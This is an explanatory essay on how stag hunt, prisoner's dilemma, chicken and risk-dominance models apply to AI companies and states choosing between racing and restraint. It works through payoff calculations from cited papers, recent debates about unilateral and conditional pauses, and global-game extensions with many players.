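# Limits of stag-hunt and risk-dominance analogies for AI cooperation

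## The stag hunt, risk dominance and their use in arguments about AI

The stag hunt is a game theory model of a situation in which people do best by cooperating, but each takes a risk by doing so. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other hunts a hare gets nothing. Philosophers use the story to think about social contracts. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to states and companies that must choose whether to restrain (hold back or slow AI development for the sake of safety) or to race (push ahead as fast as possible).

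In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) describes the obvious obstacle, which is that a firm may refuse to hold back because it expects its competitors to carry on without it. The strength of that reasoning depends on which game the firms are playing.

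### Rousseau's hunt and its neighbours

Jean-Jacques Rousseau told the story of the stag hunt in a few lines of his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Everyone in a party hunting deer understood that they had to stay at their posts, but if a hare ran past, the hunter nearest to it would chase it without scruple and care little that the others lost their prey. Rousseau was describing people with almost no foresight, and the passage is too brief to define a game. The philosopher Brian Skyrms lists some of the gaps in a lecture, *The Stag Hunt* (2001), such as how much a hare is worth and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put. The modern version fills these gaps by assuming that a hare is worth the same whatever the others do, a share of the stag is worth more than a hare, and nobody can take the stag alone.

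Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where a man who rows alone wastes his effort. Hume also thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not.

When two players each choose whether to restrain or race, four payoffs describe the game for either player. A player gets R if both restrain, P if both race, T for racing while the other restrains, and S for restraining while the other races. Comparing R with T shows the best reply to a player who restrains, and comparing P with S shows the best reply to one who races. These replies determine the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone.

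| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Restrain | Race | Both restrain; both race |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Restrain | One restrains and the other races |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Restrain | Restrain | Both restrain |

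The stag hunt is also called the trust dilemma or assurance game, because each player's rational choice depends on what they expect the other to do. A player who is sure that the other will hold back from racing wants to hold back as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, that assurance only makes racing more tempting, since racing is better for each player whatever the other does.

Chicken differs in that mutual racing is the worst outcome for both players. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) illustrates it with the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Each should keep driving if the other is going to swerve, and swerve if the other is going to keep driving. In Harmony, each player has their own reasons for restraint.

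Writers disagree about which of these games AI competition resembles. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a game-theoretic benchmark of AI safety scenarios, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

A stag hunt has two equilibria, and its definition doesn't determine which one the players will reach. One answer is that they will reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which every player prefers to the others. In the stag hunt, this is the equilibrium where everyone hunts stag. The argument, which goes back to Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining, is that the hunters know they would persuade each other to hunt stag if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking.

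In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) are not wholly convinced by the argument for choosing the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because it comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. They describe a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person, with whom you cannot communicate, accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both of you to accept, but they suspect that many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk.

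Their two-player game formalizes the hesitation. Hunting hare yields a certain payoff of x, where x is between 0 and 1. Hunting stag yields 1 if the other hunter also hunts stag and 0 if not. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p expects p from hunting stag and x from hunting hare, so stag is the better choice only if p is greater than x.

If x = 0.6, hunting stag is the better choice only for a hunter who is more than 60 per cent confident that the other will hunt it too. A player's deviation loss is what they lose by leaving an equilibrium alone while the others stay. A hunter who leaves the stag hunt for a hare goes from 1 to 0.6, a loss of 0.4, and one who tries for the stag while the other hunts hare goes from 0.6 to 0, a loss of 0.6. In a two-player, two-action game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' deviation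 losses. Here that is hare, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 is larger than 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, although each hunter would get 0.4 more if both hunted stag. In general, hare is risk-dominant when x² exceeds (1 − x)², that is, when x exceeds 1/2.

The bet has the same form as the stag hunt. Declining it costs nothing, while accepting it risks $90,000 to gain $10,000. On the scale of the hunt, x is 0.9, so you would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that the other person will cooperate.

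In any two-player stag hunt in which the players have the same payoffs, a player who deviates alone loses R − T from mutual restraint and P − S from mutual racing. Racing is risk-dominant when P − S is the larger loss. This is equivalent to T + P exceeding R + S, so racing has the higher average payoff against a player who is equally likely to race or show restraint. For restraint to be worthwhile, a player's confidence that the other will also show restraint must reach (P − S) divided by the sum of the two losses. Skyrms sets the hare at 3, the shared stag at 4 and the failed hunt at 0. The losses are then 1 and 3, so a hunter needs to be 75 per cent confident that the other will hunt the stag.

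These numbers matter even to someone who thinks the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma, because repetition can turn it into a stag hunt. Skyrms gives an example with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a 60 per cent chance of playing again after each round, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Suppose the only strategies are to defect always, or to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. Two conditional cooperators earn 7.5 each, two defectors earn 5 each, and when the strategies meet, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator 4, which is the payoff order of a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but defection is still risk-dominant, because a player loses 1 by deviating from mutual defection and only 0.5 by deviating from mutual cooperation.

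The simplest reason to expect players to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium is that a player with no idea what the other will do may treat the two actions as equally likely, and the risk-dominant action is the best reply to that guess. Another reason comes from global games, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme showed in 1990 that in two-player, two-action games, even tiny errors of this kind can leave the risk-dominant action as the only reasonable one. A third comes from evolutionary models. Skyrms reports that when members of a population adapt to one another and only rarely make mistakes, they spend almost all their time hunting hare, the risk-dominant action.

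John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced risk dominance in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), put payoff dominance first and used risk dominance only where payoff dominance gave no answer. According to van Damme and Carlsson, they knew that the justification for this ranking was questionable. Harsanyi's *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995) instead estimates how probable each equilibrium is from the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy. *Stochastic Dominance and Generalized Risk-Dominance for 2×2 Coordination Games* (Lahiri, 2026) describes this change as a reversal of the earlier priorities that puts risk dominance ahead of payoff dominance.

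Laboratory evidence does not decisively favour either criterion. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 subjects. People chose stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but across the games in which it was not, the share choosing stag by the eighth round ranged from zero to about 90 per cent. How confident a player had to be that the other would choose stag, for stag to be worth choosing, was a better predictor. The less confidence stag required, the more people chose it. Once the analysis allowed for this, whether stag was risk-dominant, meaning that the required confidence was below one half, had no detectable additional effect by the eighth round. Risk dominance therefore seems to capture something real about how people play, but behaviour changes gradually rather than at the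 sharp threshold it sets.

### The argument about AI

Applied to AI, the full argument has four premises.

1. The choice between restraining and racing is a stag hunt.
2. Its payoffs are known well enough to say how large the deviation losses are.
3. Risk dominance picks out one outcome.
4. Some process leads the actors to that outcome.

People who want cooperation usually need to claim only that the situation is a stag hunt. If it is, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, so neither party gains by breaking away while the other holds to it. An agreement could then last without enforcement, provided each party is confident that the other will keep it.

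Babic and Wong, who teach at the University of Hong Kong, make a case of this kind in *Fortune* in January 2026. Two countries can work together and catch the stag, or work alone and settle for a rabbit each. For the United States and China, the stag is partly avoiding shared mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other, and partly the commercial gains from developing AI to mutual advantage. Babic and Wong want multilateral institutions and ways of settling disputes to build the trust that this requires. Their argument for using the stag hunt is weaker than the conclusion they draw from it. They argue that a race is a contest for something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. AI models are the opposite, they say, because a company can shut users out, but one country's use of a model does not stop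 another's. This describes what sort of good AI is, but it does not show that a country would rather restrain itself alongside its rival than race ahead of a rival that restrains itself, and the stag hunt requires that preference.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) states outright that each side prefers mutual restraint to winning the race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of task.) In its payoff table, each side gets 5 if neither races. A side that races alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0, and mutual racing gives each side a payoff between 0 and 3. Winning is worth less than mutual restraint because the race brings substantial risks even for the winner. Cooperation is then both preferable and strategically viable. Whether it is also risk-dominant depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not only their order. A side that abandons mutual restraint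 loses 2, while a side that abandons mutual racing loses its full payoff, so restraint is risk-dominant only if mutual racing is worth less than 2.

Other papers derive the two equilibria from a model instead of assuming them in a payoff table. Fudenberg and Koh study a game in which two profit-maximising firms share a risk of disaster whenever their technology gets ahead of safety. Of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only pacing is when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar region for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. Both states would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing while the other races to a risky victory. The paper follows earlier work by Katzke and Futerman in treating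 trust as the obstacle in this region.

The gloomy argument starts from that fear and depends on all four premises. Suppose a state would lose three times as much by restraining while its rival races as by racing while its rival restrains. Restraint is then the better choice only if the state is more than 75 per cent confident that its rival will also restrain, and few governments have that much confidence in an adversary. Racing is the less risky choice, so states end up racing even if they all agree that mutual restraint would be better.

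*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) formalises this argument. In its model, developers compete for a large prize. Unsafe developers work faster than safe ones by a factor s but risk a disaster, which in the basic model makes them lose everything they have won. When the prize is close, developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe, provided the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s. Safety is risk-dominant only if that probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). For developers who gain 50 per cent in speed, the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where safe development is better for all but a population of developers who imitate success ends up unsafe.

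A rough calculation that counts only the final prize shows that the game inside that zone can be either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the whole prize, won at normal speed, is worth 1 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize at 1.5 times the speed but keeps it only 30 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.45, and the safe one gets nothing. Two unsafe developers get 0.225 each. This is a stag hunt in which haste is strongly risk-dominant, because a developer who deviates alone loses 0.225 when both are unsafe but only 0.05 when both are safe. If the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, which is still well inside the dilemma zone, an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 0.6, more than the 0.5 from shared safety. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer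 would cut corners even if certain that the other would be safe.

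## Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma or chicken: how uncertain payoffs decide the game

In the last example, lowering the chance of disaster from 70 to 60 per cent was enough to turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody can estimate the danger of an AI race that precisely. Writers disagree about which game describes the rivalry between the United States and China, and each view has some merit.

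### The case for each game

People who want to race seldom draw a payoff table, but their argument fits the prisoner's dilemma. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task) would give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". By racing, a state could then dominate a rival that held back, or avoid being at the mercy of one that raced. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, unless the race is so dangerous that winning would no longer be worth much.

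In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant Aschenbrenner's claim for the sake of argument and conclude that it undermines the case for racing. If superintelligence could cancel out a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would have reason to attack American data centres before the project finished. An AI that improved fast enough to overpower every army would also leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if control succeeded, whoever ran the project could stage a coup. Each state would therefore rather that nobody built superintelligence than build it first, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

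Calling the situation a trust dilemma gives little indication of how hard cooperation would be. In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. The other two payoffs seem to be swapped, since a state gets 2 for restraint alone and 0 for racing alone, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. Switching them back gives a trust dilemma in which a state needs only about 11 per cent confidence that its rival will show restraint to prefer restraint itself.

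Elsewhere they imagine another trust dilemma, in which the United States is on the verge of superintelligence. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers loss of control and Chinese supremacy equally bad, so it builds. An agreement could change that decision only by cutting the chance that China builds to below 10 per cent, so the United States would need to be more than 90 per cent confident that China would not build.

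Katzke and Futerman think imperfect inspection could provide enough confidence for mutual restraint, and say the confidence required falls as the gap in value between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But the required confidence may not fall if the outcome of restraining alone gets worse at the same time. The prospect of a rival gaining a decisive military advantage makes that outcome much worse, so it raises the confidence that restraint requires as well as making the race dangerous.

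Chicken has fewer advocates. Glenn Snyder used it alongside the prisoner's dilemma to model international politics in 1971. A case for applying it to AI development can start from the value of a lead. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a blog post sponsored by the company Mechanize, argues that AI companies can take costly precautions only if they are ahead of their competitors. Katzke and Futerman similarly observe that a very close race between states leaves no time to spare for safety. None of them calls the situation chicken. But if one racer with a comfortable lead is tolerable and a close race is a disaster, each side would most like to be the only racer, and would give way to a rival that was certain to race.

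In diplomacy, a state that proves it will hold back reassures its rival if the game is a stag hunt, but gives the rival a reason to race if the game is chicken.

### RAND's model and the harm from a second racer

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how one game can become another. In their RAND model, two countries choose at the same time between restraint, the baseline strategy, and racing, an accelerated strategy that gives less priority to reducing risk. One country will develop AGI first and get a payoff of A, while the other gets B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both suffer a harm c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

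A country that races alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also causes the harm, c. If c is smaller than g, the country gains by racing alone and the game is a prisoner's dilemma; if c is larger, the game is a stag hunt. A country whose rival is already racing will suffer the harm anyway, so it gains g by joining in.

Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. Racing alone raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.25, and coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, so g = 0.25 × 8 = 2.

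| Harm c | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Game | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | Does not arise |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt | Race |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | −1 | Stag hunt | Restrain |

Abraham and colleagues identify only the border between the two games, where the risk from racing (c) equals the gain from it (g). They do not discuss risk dominance, but it can be calculated from their payoffs. A country loses c − g by abandoning mutual restraint and g by abandoning a mutual race, so racing stays risk-dominant until c exceeds 2g. Restraint is the better choice only if a country's confidence that its rival will also show restraint exceeds g/c. With g at 2, that threshold is 67 per cent when c is 3 and 40 per cent when c is 5. A government could therefore agree with RAND that cooperation is stable once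 the risk outweighs the gain from racing, and still find racing the safer choice until the risk was twice the gain.

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding destabilising new weapons, pre-emptive strikes or repeated play makes the competition worse, although repeated play made cooperation possible in Skyrms's example. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

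In Abraham and colleagues' model, a single racer causes all the harm. They note that extra harm from a second racer would change the game, but do not work out how. Let c1 be the harm when the first country races and c2 the further harm when the second joins. A country gains by racing alone if g exceeds c1, and by joining a racer if g exceeds c2. With g still at 2, different values of c1 and c2 produce all four games.

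| c1 | c2 | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 | Chicken |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Harmony |

A full race does the same total harm, 5, in the stag hunt, chicken and harmony. Two governments could therefore agree on how dangerous a full race would be but disagree about which game they are in, because they attribute different shares of the harm to the first racer and the second. If the main danger is an AI that escapes control, most of the harm may arise when the first government starts racing. If the main danger is haste under pressure, or war between near-equals, more of the harm arises when the second joins.

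RAND's model in effect sets c2 at zero. Joining a race is then always better than staying out, if coming first is worth more than coming second and speed makes coming first more likely, so chicken and harmony cannot arise. Abraham and colleagues discuss both games in an appendix, but derive them from odder assumptions, such as a slower country being more likely to come first.

### The chance of doom and the fear of losing

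In 2026, a critic of the prisoner's dilemma framing proposed a simpler model that directly uses the probability p of doom, a catastrophe that ruins everyone. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it, doom follows with probability p, and otherwise the builder wins and the other side loses. If both build it, each is equally likely to finish first, and the probability of doom is still p.

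If doom is d times as bad as winning is good, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when the chance of doom, p, exceeds 1/(1 + d). The game then becomes a stag hunt. This threshold is 50 per cent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

The formula leaves out the harm of losing the race. A side does not lose to its rival under mutual restraint or when it races alone, so in this model the fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It does affect risk dominance, because a side that restrains itself alone is sure to lose unless doom comes first. If losing is l times as bad as winning is good, restraint is risk-dominant only when p exceeds (3 + l)/(3 + l + 2d). With doom nine times as bad as winning is good (d = 9), this threshold is about 18 per cent for l = 1 and about 31 per cent for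 l = 5. At a 15 per cent chance of doom, the game is a stag hunt in both cases, but for restraint to be the better choice, a side's confidence that its rival will also show restraint must be at least 63 per cent in the first case and 84 per cent in the second.

This model uses RAND's assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that both sides finish their systems and that each system independently has probability p of causing doom. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the stag hunt that began at 10 per cent gives way to harmony once p passes 11 per cent, because restraint is then the best reply even to a racer. If losing is five times as bad, the stag hunt lasts until p reaches about 43 per cent.

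### Why the payoffs are unsettled

These thresholds are less useful because people disagree about the chance of catastrophe. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) describes one school of thought that expects a technological revolution on the scale of the industrial one, and another that thinks an AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Decker sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. Amodei and Elon Musk, head of the rival company xAI, have put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt at 10 per cent.

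The two governments may also estimate c differently, although Abraham and colleagues assume for simplicity that they share an estimate. In RAND's model, a single sceptical government is enough to start a race. For example, a government that puts c at 1 will race even if it is certain that its rival will not. A rival that puts c at 5 would much prefer mutual restraint, but once it expects the first government to race, it does better by racing too.

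Returns earned before AGI arrives can also change the game. In an extended version of the model, AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and until it does the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress. Suppose g = 2 and c = 3, so that without interim returns, racing alone would leave a country worse off by 1. If AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the countries can expect four rounds of interim returns first. A lone racer that earns more than 0.25 extra in each of those rounds gains overall, and mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium. The further off AGI is, the smaller the commercial advantage per round that can have this effect. If careful development earns more than racing, interim returns can support restraint instead.

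The public positions of AI leaders have changed as well. Katzke and Futerman note that in 2024, two years before he called for pacing frontier AI development, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the slowdown he now wanted was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Rivals' statements of support do not show which it is, because in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, a company benefits when its rivals hold back, whatever it plans to do itself.

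Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The decision suggests that a company can find some restraint worthwhile for its own sake, and that companies choose how much restraint to exercise, which is left out of a game with only two actions.

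### Unilateral and conditional pauses

Much of a November 2026 dispute about pausing concerned how rivals would respond. The blogger Scott Alexander objected to a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which supporters believe that AI companies worried about the danger are morally obliged to stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Alexander, describes him as arguing that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that SURA would damage the fallback, in which the more careful companies stay in front and use their lead to work on safety.

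Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its research on making AI more capable and moves the staff to alignment and products. It resumes training if others do not pause in response.

The payoffs from RAND's model can show how much the condition matters. Suppose c is 3 and two companies are racing, so each gets 3. A company that stops for good gets 6 if its rival follows and 1 if it does not, so stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of the rival following is above 40 per cent. If the company will resume after a failed attempt, having lost only 0.5, a 15 per cent chance is enough.

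A conditional pause can work even in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 1, the rival would get its best payoff, 7, by racing while the company stays paused. But if it expects the company to resume racing in response, it must choose between 6 for pausing and 5 for racing. This works only if the rival believes the threat and the company can tell whether the rival has stopped. Irving points out, as Alexander had not, that companies may find a conditional pause harder to agree to than a simple one. They would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, and companies seldom make such promises.

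*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply to Vitalik in which Alexander said that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. His position is therefore closer to Irving's than the titles of their posts suggest. Vitalik objects to the fallback if both choices fail. He thinks it amounts to the same plan as an openly nationalist race, since in each case people who consider themselves the good side accelerate to stay ahead of the bad one. If both sides reason this way, each will estimate the harm from its own racing as low, and so they may end up in a prisoner's dilemma.

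The same disagreement exists about states. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. It would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland's plan makes most sense if China would rather restrain itself than race alone, or if it expects the United States to resume.

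Abraham and colleagues could reply that a rough model is still useful because it shows which quantities matter, even if nobody can measure them. For example, sharing the benefits of AGI raises B. If B rises from 2 to 6, g falls from 2 to 1, and with c at 3 the confidence required for restraint drops from 67 to 33 per cent, even though governments see the danger as unchanged. This reply works well where the direction of an effect is clear. It is less clear for warnings about the danger, because their effect depends on which harm governments come to fear. If c1 and c2 both start at 1, a warning that raises c1 to 4 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but one that raises c2 to 4 turns it into chicken, in which each government would want to convince the other that it was going to race.

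## Risk dominance with more than two players or unequal players

Even if AI competition is a stag hunt and everyone agrees on the payoffs, it may be unclear which outcome is risk-dominant, because the definition covers only two players. There are more than two leading AI companies, and neither companies nor states are equally strong. Risk dominance can be extended to more players in several ways, which give different answers. With two unequal players, the definition gives a single answer, but one player may have good reason to act against it.

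### Four rules for a larger hunt

In a paper written in 1991 and published in 1993, van Damme and Carlsson extended the stag hunt to any number of identical players. A hare is still worth x for certain, and the payoff from hunting stag rises with the number of hunters who join. They compared four rules for choosing between the two equilibria. All four agree with risk dominance for two players, but in general they disagree for more.

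The disagreement is easiest to see when the hunt succeeds only if all n hunters join. Each hunter gets 1 if it succeeds, and those who hunt stag get 0 if it fails. Hunting stag is the better choice for a hunter who thinks the chance that all the others will join is greater than x. Each rule amounts to a different way of estimating that chance.

Werner Güth's rule selects the equilibrium with the largest product of deviation losses. However large the group, a hunter who deviates loses 1 − x when everyone else hunts stag and x when everyone else hunts hare, so the rule selects hare when x exceeds 1/2. The reasoning is that each hunter imagines being the only one who does not know what the group will do, and so expects all the others to act alike, as if they were a single opponent. Van Damme and Carlsson find it somewhat counterintuitive that group size makes no difference.

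Harsanyi and Selten's rule starts with an outside observer who assumes that each hunter expects the others to act together. The observer doesn't know how confident each hunter is that the others will choose stag, and so treats every level of confidence as equally likely. Since a hunter chooses stag only if that confidence exceeds x, the observer predicts that each hunter will choose stag with probability 1 − x, independently of the rest. The hunters then adopt this forecast, so each puts the chance that all the others will choose stag at (1 − x)^(n−1). The rule therefore selects hare when x exceeds the solution of x = (1 − x)^(n−1).

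Under the global-game rule, an undecided hunter treats every possible number of stag hunters among the others, from 0 to n − 1, as equally likely. The chance that all the others hunt stag is therefore 1/n, and the rule selects hare when x exceeds 1/n.

Güth and Kalkofen select the equilibrium that is more resistant to the other. The resistance of hare is the highest probability with which each of the other hunters could independently choose stag without making a hare hunter want to switch. The resistance of stag is defined in the same way, with stag and hare swapped. The rule therefore selects the choice a hunter would make if each of the others independently chose stag with probability 1/2. They would all choose stag with probability (1/2)^(n−1), so the rule selects hare when x exceeds that.

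The table shows the value of x above which each rule selects hare.

| Players | Product of losses | Harsanyi and Selten | Global game | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.2 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

If five AI labs are in this position, with restraint as the stag and x = 0.25, each lab should restrain itself when it is more than 25 per cent confident that all four of the others will. Under the product rule that chance is 50 per cent, and under Harsanyi and Selten's rule it is 32 per cent, so both select restraint. It is 20 per cent in the global game and 6 per cent under the resistance rule, so both select racing. The labs and payoffs are the same in all four cases, which differ only in the assumption about how the others' choices depend on one another.

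The disagreement matters less if an agreement can survive one lab's defection. If restraint by any four of the five labs is enough, the cut-offs rise to 0.5, 0.43, 0.4 and 0.31, and all four rules select restraint at x = 0.25. But this assumes that a defector gets only the hare payoff, rather than a commanding lead over the four rivals that held back.

### How doubt spreads in a global game

Van Damme and Carlsson consider the reasoning behind the other three rules more or less ad hoc. The global-game rule instead follows from a fully specified game in which each player observes the payoffs with a small private error.

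Suppose five hunters each make a slightly inaccurate estimate of x, the value of hunting hare, which depends on how many hares are in the forest. A hunter whose estimate is above 1 will hunt hare whatever the others do, because a stag hunt is worth only 1 even if all five join and it succeeds. If a hunter's estimate is exactly 1, there is a one-in-five chance that the other four all made lower estimates, since each of the five is equally likely to have made the highest. Even if everyone with a lower estimate hunts stag, joining them is worth only 0.2 on average, while a hare is worth about 1. Hunters whose estimates are slightly below 1 will therefore hunt hare too.

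The other hunters can work this out, so the same argument applies to someone with a slightly lower estimate, and so on down to an estimate of 0.2. A matching argument works upwards from estimates below 0, where hunting stag is better whatever the others do, and it also stops at 0.2. A hunter who thinks a hare is worth 0.25 will therefore hunt hare, even though everyone would be much better off hunting stag together.

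Making the estimates more accurate does not help. In an example from Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000), two people can invest in a project that pays each of them θ if both invest, and θ − 1 to anyone who invests alone. Suppose each estimates θ at 0.4. The errors can be so small that both are almost certain that θ is above 0.2, almost certain that the other is almost certain, and so on for any number of levels. Yet neither invests, because the only reasonable strategy is to invest only when the estimate is above 0.5. Morris and Shin do not think people need to reason through all these levels. A player who treats every number of cooperators as equally likely will make the same choice.

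For AI labs, x would be the value of racing. A lab that thinks racing offers little may still race because a rival might think it offers more, or might worry that another rival does. The argument requires that x could be so high that a lab would race even if all the others held back, or so low that a lab would hold back even if all the others raced. No lab has to think the true value is close to either extreme.

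### Shared uncertainty and separate temptations

Van Damme and Carlsson also describe a variant closer to Rousseau's story, in which a hare happens to run past one of the hunters. Each hunter independently faces an irresistible temptation with a small probability ε, so a hunter who is not tempted learns nothing about whether the others are. Hunting stag remains an equilibrium for untempted hunters as long as the probability that none of the others is tempted, (1 − ε)^(n−1), is at least x.

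With five hunters and a 1 per cent chance that each will be tempted, cooperation can survive until x reaches 0.96, compared with 0.2 in the global game. If x is 0.25, it can survive even a 29 per cent chance that each hunter will be tempted. But everyone hunting hare is also an equilibrium, so this kind of uncertainty does not select an outcome. Cooperation is also more fragile in large groups. With 100 hunters and the same 1 per cent chance, it is possible only if x is below about 0.37.

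Van Damme and Carlsson think the choice between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the context. AI labs and states face both. All of them are trying to estimate how powerful and dangerous the next systems will be, using different evidence. A high estimate at one lab makes high estimates elsewhere more likely, as in a global game. A funding crisis, an election or a new chief executive directly affects one party, more like a hare running past one hunter. Small doubts can undermine restraint if shared uncertainty about the technology is the main problem. If separate shocks matter more, an agreement can survive as long as the shocks are rare and not too many parties have to comply.

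Public information can also stop the spread of doubt. In Morris and Shin's investment example, suppose the players share public evidence about θ with a standard error of 0.2. If each player also has private evidence with a standard error of 0.1, there is only one equilibrium. If the private standard error rises to 0.2, several equilibria can return, because the players rely more on the public evidence, which each knows the other has seen. Published safety evidence might therefore make restraint possible again without making it certain.

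Talking may help rival labs less, because each lab usually benefits from the other cooperating even when it does not cooperate itself. Morris and Shin show that the two investors can share their estimates honestly and coordinate on the better outcome if neither would benefit from the other investing when they do not invest themselves. If each would benefit, a player who does not plan to invest has reason to exaggerate their estimate, and full honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

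### When the form of the errors matters

In van Damme and Carlsson's model, the size of the players' errors makes no difference to the global-game rule. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the approach to games with any number of players and actions in which cooperation by some makes it more attractive to others. They proved that only one way of playing survives as the errors vanish, but which one may depend on fine details of how the errors are distributed, so applying the rule to these games may require detailed knowledge of the errors.

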